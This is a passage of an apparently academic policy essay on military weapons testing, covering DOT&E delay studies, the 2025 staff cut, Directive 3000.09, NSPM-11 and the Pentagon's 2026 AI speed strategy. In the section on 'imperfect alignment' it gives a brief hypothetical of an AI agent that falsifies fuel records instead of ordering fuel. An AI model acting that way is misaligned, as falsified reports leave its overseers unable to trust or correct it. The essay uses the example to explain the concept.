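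Legal liability is usually weak in war. A battery crew that makes an honest mistake has generally committed no crime. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined nobody. After White's death, according to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at battalion headquarters, but Central Command announced that discipline was not warranted. Victims also find it hard to sue a foreign state. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655. In 1996, eight years after the shootdown, the United States agreed to pay the families of Iranian victims $61.8 million, about 6 percent of the price of a billion-dollar ship like the Vincennes, without admitting liability.

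An investigation can also direct blame away from the people best able to prevent the next accident. The official report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. Unless the contractor and the officials who set the requirements are held responsible, even a large payment may do little to change how they design the next system.

Allies have more influence than foreign victims because they can withhold aircraft, bases and political support. The British inquiry thanked the US Army for its cooperation, sent it the full report, and asked British officers at Central Command to follow up on the American response. But an ally's access to information has limits. The British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee noted in its *Twenty-First Report*, from 2007, that the Tornado inquiry took 12 months, against a target of 14 weeks, partly because of trouble getting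 American technical data in a usable format. Britain also struggled to persuade the United States to declassify its report on a separate case, in which an American aircraft killed a British soldier.

Working with allies can even slow a remedy. The same Public Accounts Committee found that Britain had delayed a new system for identifying friendly forces by six years while it waited for its allies to decide. Each country wanted equipment that would work with the others', so none could easily move first.

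Public opinion works best as a check on a government when the victims are its own citizens. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence progress in combat identification* records that the committee's chairman asked for an audit of the ministry's progress on telling friend from foe after several British deaths in Iraq in March 2003. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that he had placed the summary of the Tornado inquiry in its library. Central Command did release its findings on White, though it took more than 20 months. Iranian families, by contrast, had no vote in American elections and no member of Congress to ask questions for them.

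Voters in a state at war may also care more about winning than about foreign deaths. Rivalry then makes delay more damaging to the state and also reduces the share of the consequences it bears for harming others.

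## How much testing delays weapons

In the formula for how long a selfish state tests, each month of testing delays the weapon by a month. The race-to-the-bottom argument depends on these delays being long, because a state that could finish its tests in two weeks would gain little by skipping them. Pentagon officials have twice studied why American weapons arrive late, and both times they found that conducting the tests was seldom the reason. However, their method leaves out part of what a state could gain by cutting tests.

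### Who tests American weapons

Contractors, laboratories and military organizations do developmental testing while a weapon's design can still change, to find out whether it works. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers, sailors or pilots use the weapon under realistic combat conditions before the Pentagon approves full production. A radio that works on an engineer's bench may fail operational testing because a soldier wearing gloves can't press the buttons.

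The armed services run their own operational tests, and in 1983 Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to oversee those tests from outside the services. According to GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), DOT&E approves the test plans of every program on its oversight list and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress. It has less power than the offices that certify submarines, because acquisition officials make the final decision about production.

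The law requires this oversight only for large programs. Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) puts the thresholds at $525 million for research and development or $3 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. DOT&E can choose to oversee smaller programs too, but cheap AI software could affect many weapons without reaching either threshold.

### Why programs ran late

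In *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition* (2011), Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, reviewed 67 major programs with long delays or large cost overruns. He sorted the causes of delay into five groups, and a program could fall into more than one. Testing had revealed performance problems in 56 programs. Only 8 had trouble conducting the tests, such as a shortage of time on test ranges or faulty instruments.

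DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report* extended the study to 115 programs, each at least six months late:

| Cause of delay | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Performance problems found in testing | 87 | 76% |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 63% |
| Manufacturing, software, integration or quality control | 61 | 53% |
| Trouble conducting the test | 26 | 23% |

The clearest case of a test causing a delay is FBCB2, an Army command network. Its operational test happened a year late because the unit meant to use it had been sent abroad, though the network may already have been ready.

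The E-2D Hawkeye, a Navy radar aircraft, was late for a different reason, a fault found in operational testing. Its link to other radars created many more duplicate tracks than the older version did, so one aircraft could appear as two. The Navy postponed full production while it looked for the cause. A false missile track had led to Lieutenant White's death in 2003, so this delay seems justified.

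DOT&E concluded that programs are delayed by fixing faults rather than by testing. That is a fair defence of the testers, but a state racing its rivals can still save much more time by skipping a test than the test itself would take, because it also skips the repair, at least until the fault appears in service. It gets the weapon early, with the fault still in it. States are most tempted to accept this when any remaining faults are likely to be rare.

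Another limitation of the studies is that Gilmore measured delay against each program's latest published schedule, which normally includes time for tests. A six-month test that takes six months therefore counts as no delay. The numbers show how often testing disrupted a schedule, but not how much shorter the schedule could have been without it.

DOT&E also has an interest in the result, since its authority depends on the belief that tests are worthwhile, and its own staff classified the causes of delay. Some of these judgments must have been difficult. Gilmore counted FBCB2 as delayed by the test alone, but DOT&E's larger study found no such program, so FBCB2 had either been dropped from the sample or been assigned a second cause. DOT&E also found no statistical evidence that problems conducting tests made delays longer, but only 26 programs had these problems, so it could have missed a modest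 effect.

The best answer to the suspicion of bias is a separate study commissioned by the Pentagon's acquisition office, which had heard the complaints about testing from people in acquisition. The study team interviewed senior officials responsible for programs and for testing, and found no significant evidence that testers typically add unplanned cost or delay.

### What a test costs

Gilmore also examined 78 programs and found that operational testing added an average of 0.65 percent to acquisition costs, or about $20 million for a $3 billion program. Only 7 of the 78 programs spent more than 1.5 percent. The average excludes developmental testing, which would raise the total. GAO adds that paying for operational testing can still be difficult, because the bill arrives near the end of a program, when most of the development money is gone.

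Testing cost more, relative to the program's total cost, for cheap programs and for weapons that a test destroys. Many drones fit both descriptions. Suppose an army wants to show that a one-way attack drone fails less than once in 100 flights. By the rule of thumb for rare failures, it needs 300 flights without a failure, and each flight uses up a drone. Those 300 drones add 1 percent to the cost of buying 30,000 drones but 30 percent to the cost of buying 1,000.

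The number of trials also depends on what testers measure. DOT&E points out that recording a quantity, such as how far a missile lands from its target, can cut the size of a test by half or more compared with recording only hits and misses. Better methods can therefore speed up a program without making it less careful.

Even a short delay can lead to a dispute, as GAO's account of the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford shows. In 2007 the Navy agreed with DOT&E to hold a shock trial on the ship, in which a charge explodes underwater nearby to reveal weaknesses in the ship and its equipment. In 2011 the Navy decided to test the next carrier in the class instead. GAO reported in 2015 that a trial on the Ford could delay its deployment by one to six months, or 1 to 6 percent of the eight years since the agreement. Waiting for the next ship would delay the findings by five to seven years.

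The Navy had a real reason to put off the trial, because Congress required 11 carriers and the fleet was one short. DOT&E answered that the shortage would last at least five years with or without the trial, and GAO noted that construction and technical problems might delay the ship anyway. The Navy finally held the trial in 2021, more than a year before the ship's first deployment.

Another dispute was over the cost of testing a new destroyer's radar and combat system. DOT&E wanted the Navy to test them on an unmanned ship, since firing missiles at a crewed ship is too dangerous. This would cost $320 million to $470 million, although the Navy might recover about $230 million by reusing the equipment. The Navy preferred to combine simulations with more limited trials. In DOT&E's *FY 2013 Annual Report*, Gilmore objected that simulations had failed to reproduce many results from the existing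 unmanned test ship, which had revealed critical problems in the defences of other vessels.

Testing rarely added such large costs. The services named 42 of 454 programs, or 9 percent, in which they had a significant dispute with DOT&E between 2010 and 2014. GAO examined ten of the worst and found that DOT&E had valid concerns in all ten, but that only three involved considerable cost or delay. This is stronger evidence than DOT&E's own studies because the cases came from the services, which had opposed DOT&E in these disputes.

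### The reformers' case

People who want the Pentagon to buy weapons faster have long complained about testing. Inside Defense's *New GAO report refutes notion DOD weapons testers impede acquisition programs* says GAO's findings came soon after legislation aimed at obstacles supposedly created by Gilmore's office. According to the Project On Government Oversight's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits*, one critic claimed that operational testing added "gridlock".

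Some complaints are well founded. Service officials told GAO that DOT&E could take a long time to approve a plan, and that its senior officials sometimes rejected what its working staff had accepted. DOT&E formally turned down only 14 test documents in five years while approving 620, but those figures do not measure how long the approved ones waited. Waiting for a test range can also delay a finished weapon. In 2026 the House Armed Services Committee proposed a national register of test facilities, including private ones, and new regional test centres.

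Reformers also object that testers demand more than the written requirements. Gilmore admitted doing this and gave the P-8A as his reason. The Navy uses this aircraft to hunt submarines, but it could have met all its key requirements without being able to find one. A manager who has built exactly what the contract required may still feel that the testers have changed the standard.

The most serious complaint is that operational testing comes too late. A fault found after engineers have settled the design is harder to fix, and production may already have begun. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared Pentagon policy with the practice of leading companies, which test in short, repeated rounds during design. GAO made 13 recommendations to bring the Pentagon closer to this approach. Reformers and testers largely agree on this point, since Gilmore had also argued that earlier and more thorough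 testing would reveal problems when they were cheaper to fix.

### When the model changes before the test ends

Testing delays could matter more for AI because its useful life may be so short. The table shows how much of a system's useful life would pass before it entered service if the test began the day the system was ready.

| Replaced after | 6-month test | 1-month test | 1-week test |
|---|---|---|---|
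| 30 years | 1.7% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 1 year | 50% | 8% | 2% |
| 2 months | all of it | 50% | 12% |

A testing delay that hardly matters for a ship could last as long as a language model stays in use. Kane and Chaudhry argue that "test now, deploy forever" no longer works for generative models, which do many tasks and keep changing. In 2026 the Pentagon ordered that new models be deployed within 30 days of release, which rules out long tests before deployment unless someone grants an exception.

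But the table overstates the loss, because an army can keep using the last version that passed while it tests a newer one. Suppose a test takes three months, and testers examine one model at a time, always starting with the newest. The model in service is then between three and six months old. If the developer releases a model every month, three test teams working in rotation would keep the model in service between three and four months old. So part of the delay depends on how many testers the army employs.

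A lag of that size is modest by military standards. If the US military is five or ten years behind the frontier, as Scharre suggested, even a six-month test would account for at most a tenth of the gap. A short lag matters more when the update responds to something the enemy has just done. If an enemy starts jamming a drone's radio, a fix that arrives three months later may be useless.

The weekly release of a chatbot is also a poor guide to how often a weapon needs to change. An army can freeze the program that recognises targets while updating the one that drafts reports. Freezing the targeting program keeps earlier test results valid for longer, though it does not protect the program against a changing enemy.

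### Continuous testing and its costs

For software that does have to change, the usual proposal is continuous testing. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Testers build a large set of trials, many of them simulated, and record how the current version performs.
2. Each update goes through the same trials automatically, and testers look for anything that has become worse.
3. If the update affects an important function, ordinary users try it in the field before it reaches every unit.
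4. Users report errors in service, and testers turn each error into a new trial.

Congress has begun to fund some testing tools. The defence act for fiscal 2026 includes a digital test environment and a pilot program to use commercial software for testing, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the committee's bill for 2027 would add a program to track and correct AI faults during testing and use. The bill would also create a framework for deploying AI models faster.

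Automatic tests save time, but they make testing a recurring expense. Suppose a program spends Gilmore's average of 0.65 percent of its cost on operational testing, then updates its software every month for ten years. If each update needs only a twentieth of the original testing, testing all 120 updates costs six times as much as the original test, which brings the total to about 4.6 percent of the program's cost. This is still a small share, but the spending continues long after the weapon enters service.

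Rare faults are a harder problem, because ruling them out can take years of field trials on an unchanged system. If the model changes every month, testers who run 20 trials a day complete about 600 before they have to start again, unless they can show that the update didn't change the relevant behaviour. Six hundred trials without a failure can rule out only faults that occur in more than about 1 in 200 trials.

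A monthly automatic test that gives each new model a single score could also miss a weakness that a slower analysis would find. DOT&E's 2014 report describes a targeting system for Navy helicopters that appeared to meet its requirements when analysts averaged all the results. A more careful analysis showed that it was failing badly under one set of conditions.

All this requires people, and the Pentagon has been short of them. In February 2026, the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled 3 of its 10 authorized posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Two months later, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A council meant to help different parts of the department with such work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials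 blamed other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI.

### The cut to DOT&E in 2025

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff by about half. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office had 94 people, 82 civilian and 12 military. Hegseth allowed it 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support.

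Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, about 0.03 percent of the fiscal 2026 request for national defence. The saving comes to about $6 million for each staff member removed, so most of it would have to come from contractors and other spending.

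Unnamed officials gave another explanation, saying that the services had long resented the office and that its decision to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's $175 billion missile defence project, had especially annoyed senior leaders. Officials feared that its involvement would slow the project and make it more expensive. One source said the office had been told that Golden Dome "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump".

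If this account is right, the motive resembles the budget pressure on the V-22 more than fear of a foreign rival. Golden Dome is meant to stop foreign missiles, so rivalry may explain why the project exists, but it doesn't necessarily explain the wish to avoid scrutiny. Hegseth's appeal to speed fits the race-to-the-bottom argument better, though a defense secretary can want speed for many reasons besides rivalry.

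Senator Jack Reed, the leading Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut "reckless and damaging" and warned that troops might receive untested systems. *Senate defense committee seeks review of Hegseth's cuts to independent weapons testers* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that the committee told GAO in July 2025 to review the reorganization. Senator Warren's office complained that the Pentagon had refused to give Congress any study that justified the cut or the estimated savings.

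GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that some of the authorized civilian posts came back:

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

DOT&E also cut its oversight list by about a third, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, a drop that GAO attributes to several factors. Because the list shrank, the number of programs per authorized civilian post rose only from about three to about four, but some of the remaining staff told GAO that they now oversaw weapons outside their expertise. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

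Staff also worried that the services could use the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for developing weapons, to avoid some operational tests. An AI program on that route could get less scrutiny than one on a slower route. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon. The cut has reduced assurance, but its effect on safety is unknown.

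There is little sign yet that shrinking the testing office has made weapons arrive sooner. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon was still struggling to deliver technology quickly, and recommended that programs start with more mature technologies. One year is too short to judge the change, since weapons programs last for decades. But if the earlier studies were right about why weapons are late, a smaller testing office probably would not speed them up much.

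In August 2026 the Pentagon removed DOT&E's public reports from its website, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The Pentagon said it removed them to strengthen operational security. POGO found that only the links had been removed and that the files were still on the website on August 17, and it published its own copies. A letter to Hegseth that month from Senator Warren's office (2026), also signed by Representative Donald Norcross, repeated that Congress had received no analysis to justify the reorganization.

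The Pentagon's explanation is somewhat plausible, but the reports also let foreign governments see that the United States tested its weapons and admitted when they failed.

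## US rules on autonomous weapons as a unilateral commitment

A state can go further than publishing its test reports by committing itself to careful testing, which may remove a rival's reason to rush. The United States has had written rules on autonomous weapons since 2012, and it promoted similar ones abroad in 2023. Whether the US rules could reassure a rival depends on how hard they are to abandon.

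### Why a promise needs a cost

A commitment device is a step that makes it hard for a state to break a promise. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why a state might want one. A general who burns the bridge behind his army cannot retreat, so the enemy has to believe he will fight. A testing rule would instead work by convincing a rival that the state will hold back.

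In a 1997 article, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to make such a signal believable. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer a consequence only if they break their word, such as humiliation in front of their own voters. They sink costs when they spend money up front that they can't recover whatever they do later, as when a government mobilizes troops.

The stag hunt between North and South shows the difference. South will be careful if it thinks North is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. Suppose South doesn't know whether North is cautious or hasty. A cautious North gets 2.5 points from rushing alone, and a hasty North gets 4. Either kind gets 3 points if both states are careful and 2 if both rush.

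If North merely announces that it will test its weapons, South learns nothing. A hasty North would make the same announcement, because it gains when South is careful.

Now suppose North promises to be careful and faces a penalty if it breaks the promise. When South is careful, a hasty North gets 3 points for keeping the promise and 4, before the penalty, for breaking it. If the penalty is more than one point, even a hasty North will keep the promise, so South can be careful without knowing which kind of North it faces.

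North could instead sink 2.5 points into a test range. A cautious North will use the range and get 2 points of value back, so it pays a net 0.5 to move from 2 points to 3. A hasty North won't use the range, so it would pay the full 2.5 to move from 2 points to 4, a gain of only 2. South can therefore infer that a North with a range is cautious. The signal works only because the range is worth more to a state that intends to test. If the net cost were the same for both, a hasty North would be more willing to build the range, because it has more to gain from being trusted.

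None of this helps if South does better by rushing no matter what North does. That is the case in the first table of the two-state game, where a firm promise by North to be careful would only cut North's payoff from 2 to 1 and raise South's from 2 to 4.

So the US rule will make a rival more careful only if the rival sees it, expects it to last and prefers to be careful when the US is. It may also matter who is ahead, since in Armstrong's model a promise makes the race safer only if it comes from the state that is behind.

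### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its guidelines were meant to make failures that lead to "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

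The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, like a missile that steers itself to a ship an officer has picked. The directive bans neither kind, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US officials deliberately left this phrase flexible.

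Both kinds of weapon must go through realistic developmental and operational testing. The results must give enough confidence that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it keeps to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off the engagement or ask the operator. The testing requirement applies whichever purchasing route a program takes, so on paper it also covers the "middle tier" that worried DOT&E's staff. A weapon whose behaviour changes, for example through machine learning, must be tested again.

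Autonomous weapons also need the approval of senior officials at two points:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
2. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

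A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission or targets starts the process over.

The directive has broad exclusions, including cyber weapons, mines and any system that is not itself a weapon. Targeting software such as Maven, which helped select targets in Iran, seems to fall under the last exclusion. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the Pentagon would need a new definition to treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system.

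Some weapons covered by the directive are exempt from the senior review. One exemption is for systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and the targets are equipment rather than people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, the mode Hawley says was involved in Lieutenant White's death, would probably qualify, but it would still have to pass its tests.

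Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt too. Just Security notes that some of these weapons could operate fully autonomously, and that armed forces field them as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A new order could remove human control without any change to the hardware. The directive would require a senior review first, but observers abroad could not tell whether it had happened.

The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". A rival most needs reassurance in those circumstances, when a war has started or seems close.

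The directive is public, but its application is much harder to see. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a 2019 finding by congressional researchers that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review since the Pentagon created it seven years earlier. Asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons. Perhaps no weapon had needed the review, or perhaps the reviews were secret. China or Russia would find it difficult to judge whether the rule had ever stopped anything.

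### The Political Declaration and the 2024 memorandum

The directive binds only the Pentagon. In November 2023, the State Department published shared principles for other governments, called the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it say they will test military AI rigorously for well-defined uses throughout its life. They also say they will monitor systems that keep learning, so that an update does not weaken a critical safety feature. The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. The Congressional Research Service counted 58 endorsing states as of November 27, 2024, not including China or Russia.

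President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), issued in October 2024, covered AI across the national security agencies, including much of the software that the directive leaves out. An accompanying framework required agencies to test high-impact AI in realistic conditions before using it and prohibited them from removing humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

### What happened to the rules

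Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its guidance on June 5, 2026, about 19 months after Biden issued the memorandum. The rescission required only his signature on the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to adoption.

The new memorandum still calls for testing, evaluation, verification and validation as part of "rigorous" measures, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods. But it also directs that the most advanced models be available to national security staff "without delay", and it doesn't specify how much testing should come first.

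The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to the Russian outlet RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, which draws on The Washington Post.

The Pentagon must now also review the directive every year. CSIS notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. Regular reviews help a rule keep up with the technology, but they make it a weaker promise. Suppose South thinks each review has a 10 percent chance of ending the testing requirement. The chance that the requirement survives five reviews is then 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, which is below the two-thirds South needs in the stag hunt. If the chance of ending it were 5 percent at each review, the requirement would have a 77 percent chance of surviving all five, and South could be careful.

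The Political Declaration has faded. NSPM-11 does not mention it, and the Congressional Research Service's March 2026 account reports no American withdrawal and gives no count of endorsers more recent than 2024.

| Rule | Who can end it for the United States | Main cost of ending it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon leaders | An explanation to Congress | Update overdue at the end of September 2026 |
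| Political Declaration | The president | Criticism from other endorsers | No withdrawal reported by March 2026 |
| NSM-25 | The president | Almost none | Rescinded in June 2026 |

Congress has made the directive slightly harder to abandon. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. The 2025 act requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

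These laws tie the Pentagon's hands in Fearon's sense, but only weakly, because the likely penalty is a difficult congressional hearing. None of them requires testing, so the Pentagon's testing rules could be waived. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January created a board to waive requirements that are not in statute.

A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would do more. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would write the review process into law, set criteria for testing and create a register of failures and near misses. It would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. DOT&E would have to check that weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, and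 a rival might reasonably give the budget more weight than the law.

The bill's contents still seemed unsettled in early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about support for a new autonomous warfare command. If the testing provisions fail this time, they may get another chance because Democrats won both chambers in November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) predicts that Jack Reed, whose bill supplied much of the committee's text, will become the committee's chairman in January.

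### Whether rivals responded

No public evidence shows that a rival tests its weapons more carefully because of the American rules. Secrecy could hide such a change, particularly in China, whose armed forces publish little about their tests, but the diplomatic record does not suggest one.

The United States has moved towards China's position, at least by the rough measure of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Both countries endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed document and China did not. At the third summit, in Spain in early 2026, neither signed the joint declaration, and Israel and Russia also refused, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The declaration therefore lacks the support of the United States, China and Russia,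 the three states whose rivalry matters most.

RTVI reports that American and Russian diplomats cut requirements from a draft at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, in the last hours of a closed session in September 2026. The draft had required such weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable", and had required a person to check targets chosen by AI before a strike. The Washington Post pointed out that the deleted passages resembled parts of the Pentagon's own directive. A government may have good reasons to accept a rule at home that it rejects in a treaty, since it can interpret and change its own rule, but that freedom also gives rivals a reason to doubt the rule.

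In November, nearly 100 countries pressed for binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the conference settled for two more years of work on rules that may be optional.

Russia may not want to match American caution. CIGI quotes a Russian diplomat who said in 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control and that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". China's position is less clear, but its analysts do monitor American rules. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) discussed NSPM-11 within three weeks of its signing and noted that it rescinded Biden's memorandum. If the 2024 rules had persuaded the Chinese government, it would have learned very quickly that they were gone.

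American officials have also said for years that they might be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if competitors did. The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 but not published, goes further. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes its statement that adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

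A conditional promise can work well between states that deal with each other repeatedly, because each has something to lose by cheating. But it requires them to judge how careful the others are, and they usually see only the others' capabilities. Harici's *Pentagon warns China and Russia lead US in autonomous weapons development*, citing The New York Times, reports that the Pentagon reached its view of China's progress after studying a military parade in September 2025. The public text of NSPM-11 gives no evidence for Trump's claim that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight."

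If the Pentagon is right that it has fallen behind, Armstrong's model implies that a binding promise would do the most good if it came from the United States. But the state that is behind is also the one most tempted to believe that such a promise is too risky to make.

The closest thing to a reciprocal commitment came on November 19, 2026, when Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that no major military operation should rest on a decision by AI alone. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no military limits. Neither government published rules or a way to check them. Because the understanding concerns who makes the decision, an army could honour it while using untested software.

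This record is a poor test of Schelling's idea, because the United States never made a commitment that was hard to back out of. It shows only that rules the country could revoke and applied in secret did not visibly change what rivals do.

### Cheap talk, or useful anyway

The Political Declaration comes fairly close to what economists call cheap talk, a statement that a party can make and break without penalty. NSM-25 turned out to be almost as easy to abandon. Human Rights Watch called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons, and experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision mostly helped officials navigate the review, without adding major new limits.

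The rules have had more visible influence on allies. Hicks said in 2023 that the revised directive would help keep the United States a global leader in safety as well as in new systems, according to Edwards (2023). In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted the principle that its personnel would exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" over AI, and NATO's principles of October 2021 use the same words. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Shared wording makes it easier for allies to work together and to complain when one of them falls short, though it does not prove that they test their weapons in the same way. Allies also have leverage that foreign victims lack, as the aftermath of the Tornado shootdown showed.

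A policy can reassure allies without restraining rivals, however. Forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, which suggests that some kind of norm is spreading, though mainly among states that were not competing in military AI.

The better defence of the directive is that it can improve American weapons even if no rival responds. If accidents would hurt a state more than rushing would help it, being careful is its best choice whatever the other side does. The state may still need a rule, because the people who run its programs face different incentives. Portsmouth Naval Shipyard stopped inspecting pipe joints without telling headquarters, and the V-22's managers cut tests to save time and money. A rule can constrain program managers without persuading China of anything, as long as an official can refuse approval. The directive names several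 officials who can.

How well this works depends on whether programs follow the rules, and the evidence is mixed. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 review by GAO, which surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the department's six principles for responsible AI. But four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system once it was in use. Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

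Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles come from a memo and are "not a department instruction". Directive 3000.09 has more authority than the memo. A program manager can't lawfully ignore the directive, but the deputy secretary can waive its requirement for senior review, and the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite the rest.

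## The Pentagon's 2026 drive for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began working on other rules months before the review of the directive. On January 9, 2026, less than two months before the United States went to war with Iran, he signed a six-page AI strategy. It described military AI as a race and directed officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

### What Hegseth ordered

The Department of War memorandum set up seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Swarm Forge, is for drone swarms. Another, Agent Network, is for AI agents that help commanders plan campaigns and attack targets. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. A third project, GenAI.mil, is a platform that offers commercial language models to the Pentagon's three million staff.

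Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers to make the latest models deployable within 30 days of their public release. Meeting this deadline is now a primary criterion for buying models. The 30 days start at public release, so testers have more time if a supplier gives them early access. The same deadline applies to models that draft letters and models that suggest targets.

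He also created the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of "blockers" to eliminate includes "test and evaluation and certification", along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. Air University reports that in a speech that month he called the group a "barrier removal SWAT team" and said "we are blowing up" the barriers.

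Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, runs the board and receives the monthly progress reports on the seven projects. He therefore has to show fast progress and can also waive the checks that slow it down, two jobs that SUBSAFE keeps in separate offices.

The Pentagon also measures success by speed. The AI office must report how fast each project deploys its systems, rank a wider group of AI efforts "by speed and impact", and use data on usage and mission impact to decide which ones keep their funding. None of the required measures counts errors or accidents, although a system that often failed might score badly on mission impact. Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts that managers judged this way will move effort away from safety work that nobody measures.

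### What "imperfect alignment" means

Hegseth defends these orders by writing that the Pentagon must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

In AI research, alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what people want from it. An AI agent told to keep a base's fuel stocks above a minimum would be badly aligned if it altered the records instead of ordering fuel, whereas a program that mistakes a bus for a tank is unreliable. Hegseth doesn't define the word. Elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligned" for policies that agree with each other, so he may have meant poor coordination between offices. But the AI meaning seems more likely, because the passage is about adopting AI quickly. If so, he was willing to field systems that sometimes pursue the wrong aim, but he doesn't say how often or for which tasks.

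The comparison could be true without being a reason to skip a test. In the earlier formula for how long a selfish state tests, suppose that each month of delay causes a loss of 2 and that the expected loss from accidents with an untested weapon is 20. A year's delay would cause a loss of 24, so the risk of moving slowly does outweigh the risk of an accident. But three and a half months of testing would cause a loss of only 7 from delay and would cut the expected loss from accidents to 10, for a total of 17. Stopping after one month would leave the total at about 18.4. The state needs to know whether another month of testing would reduce the expected loss from accidents by more than the delay adds, and it can't learn that by comparing the two total risks.

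### Assurance in Memorandum 11

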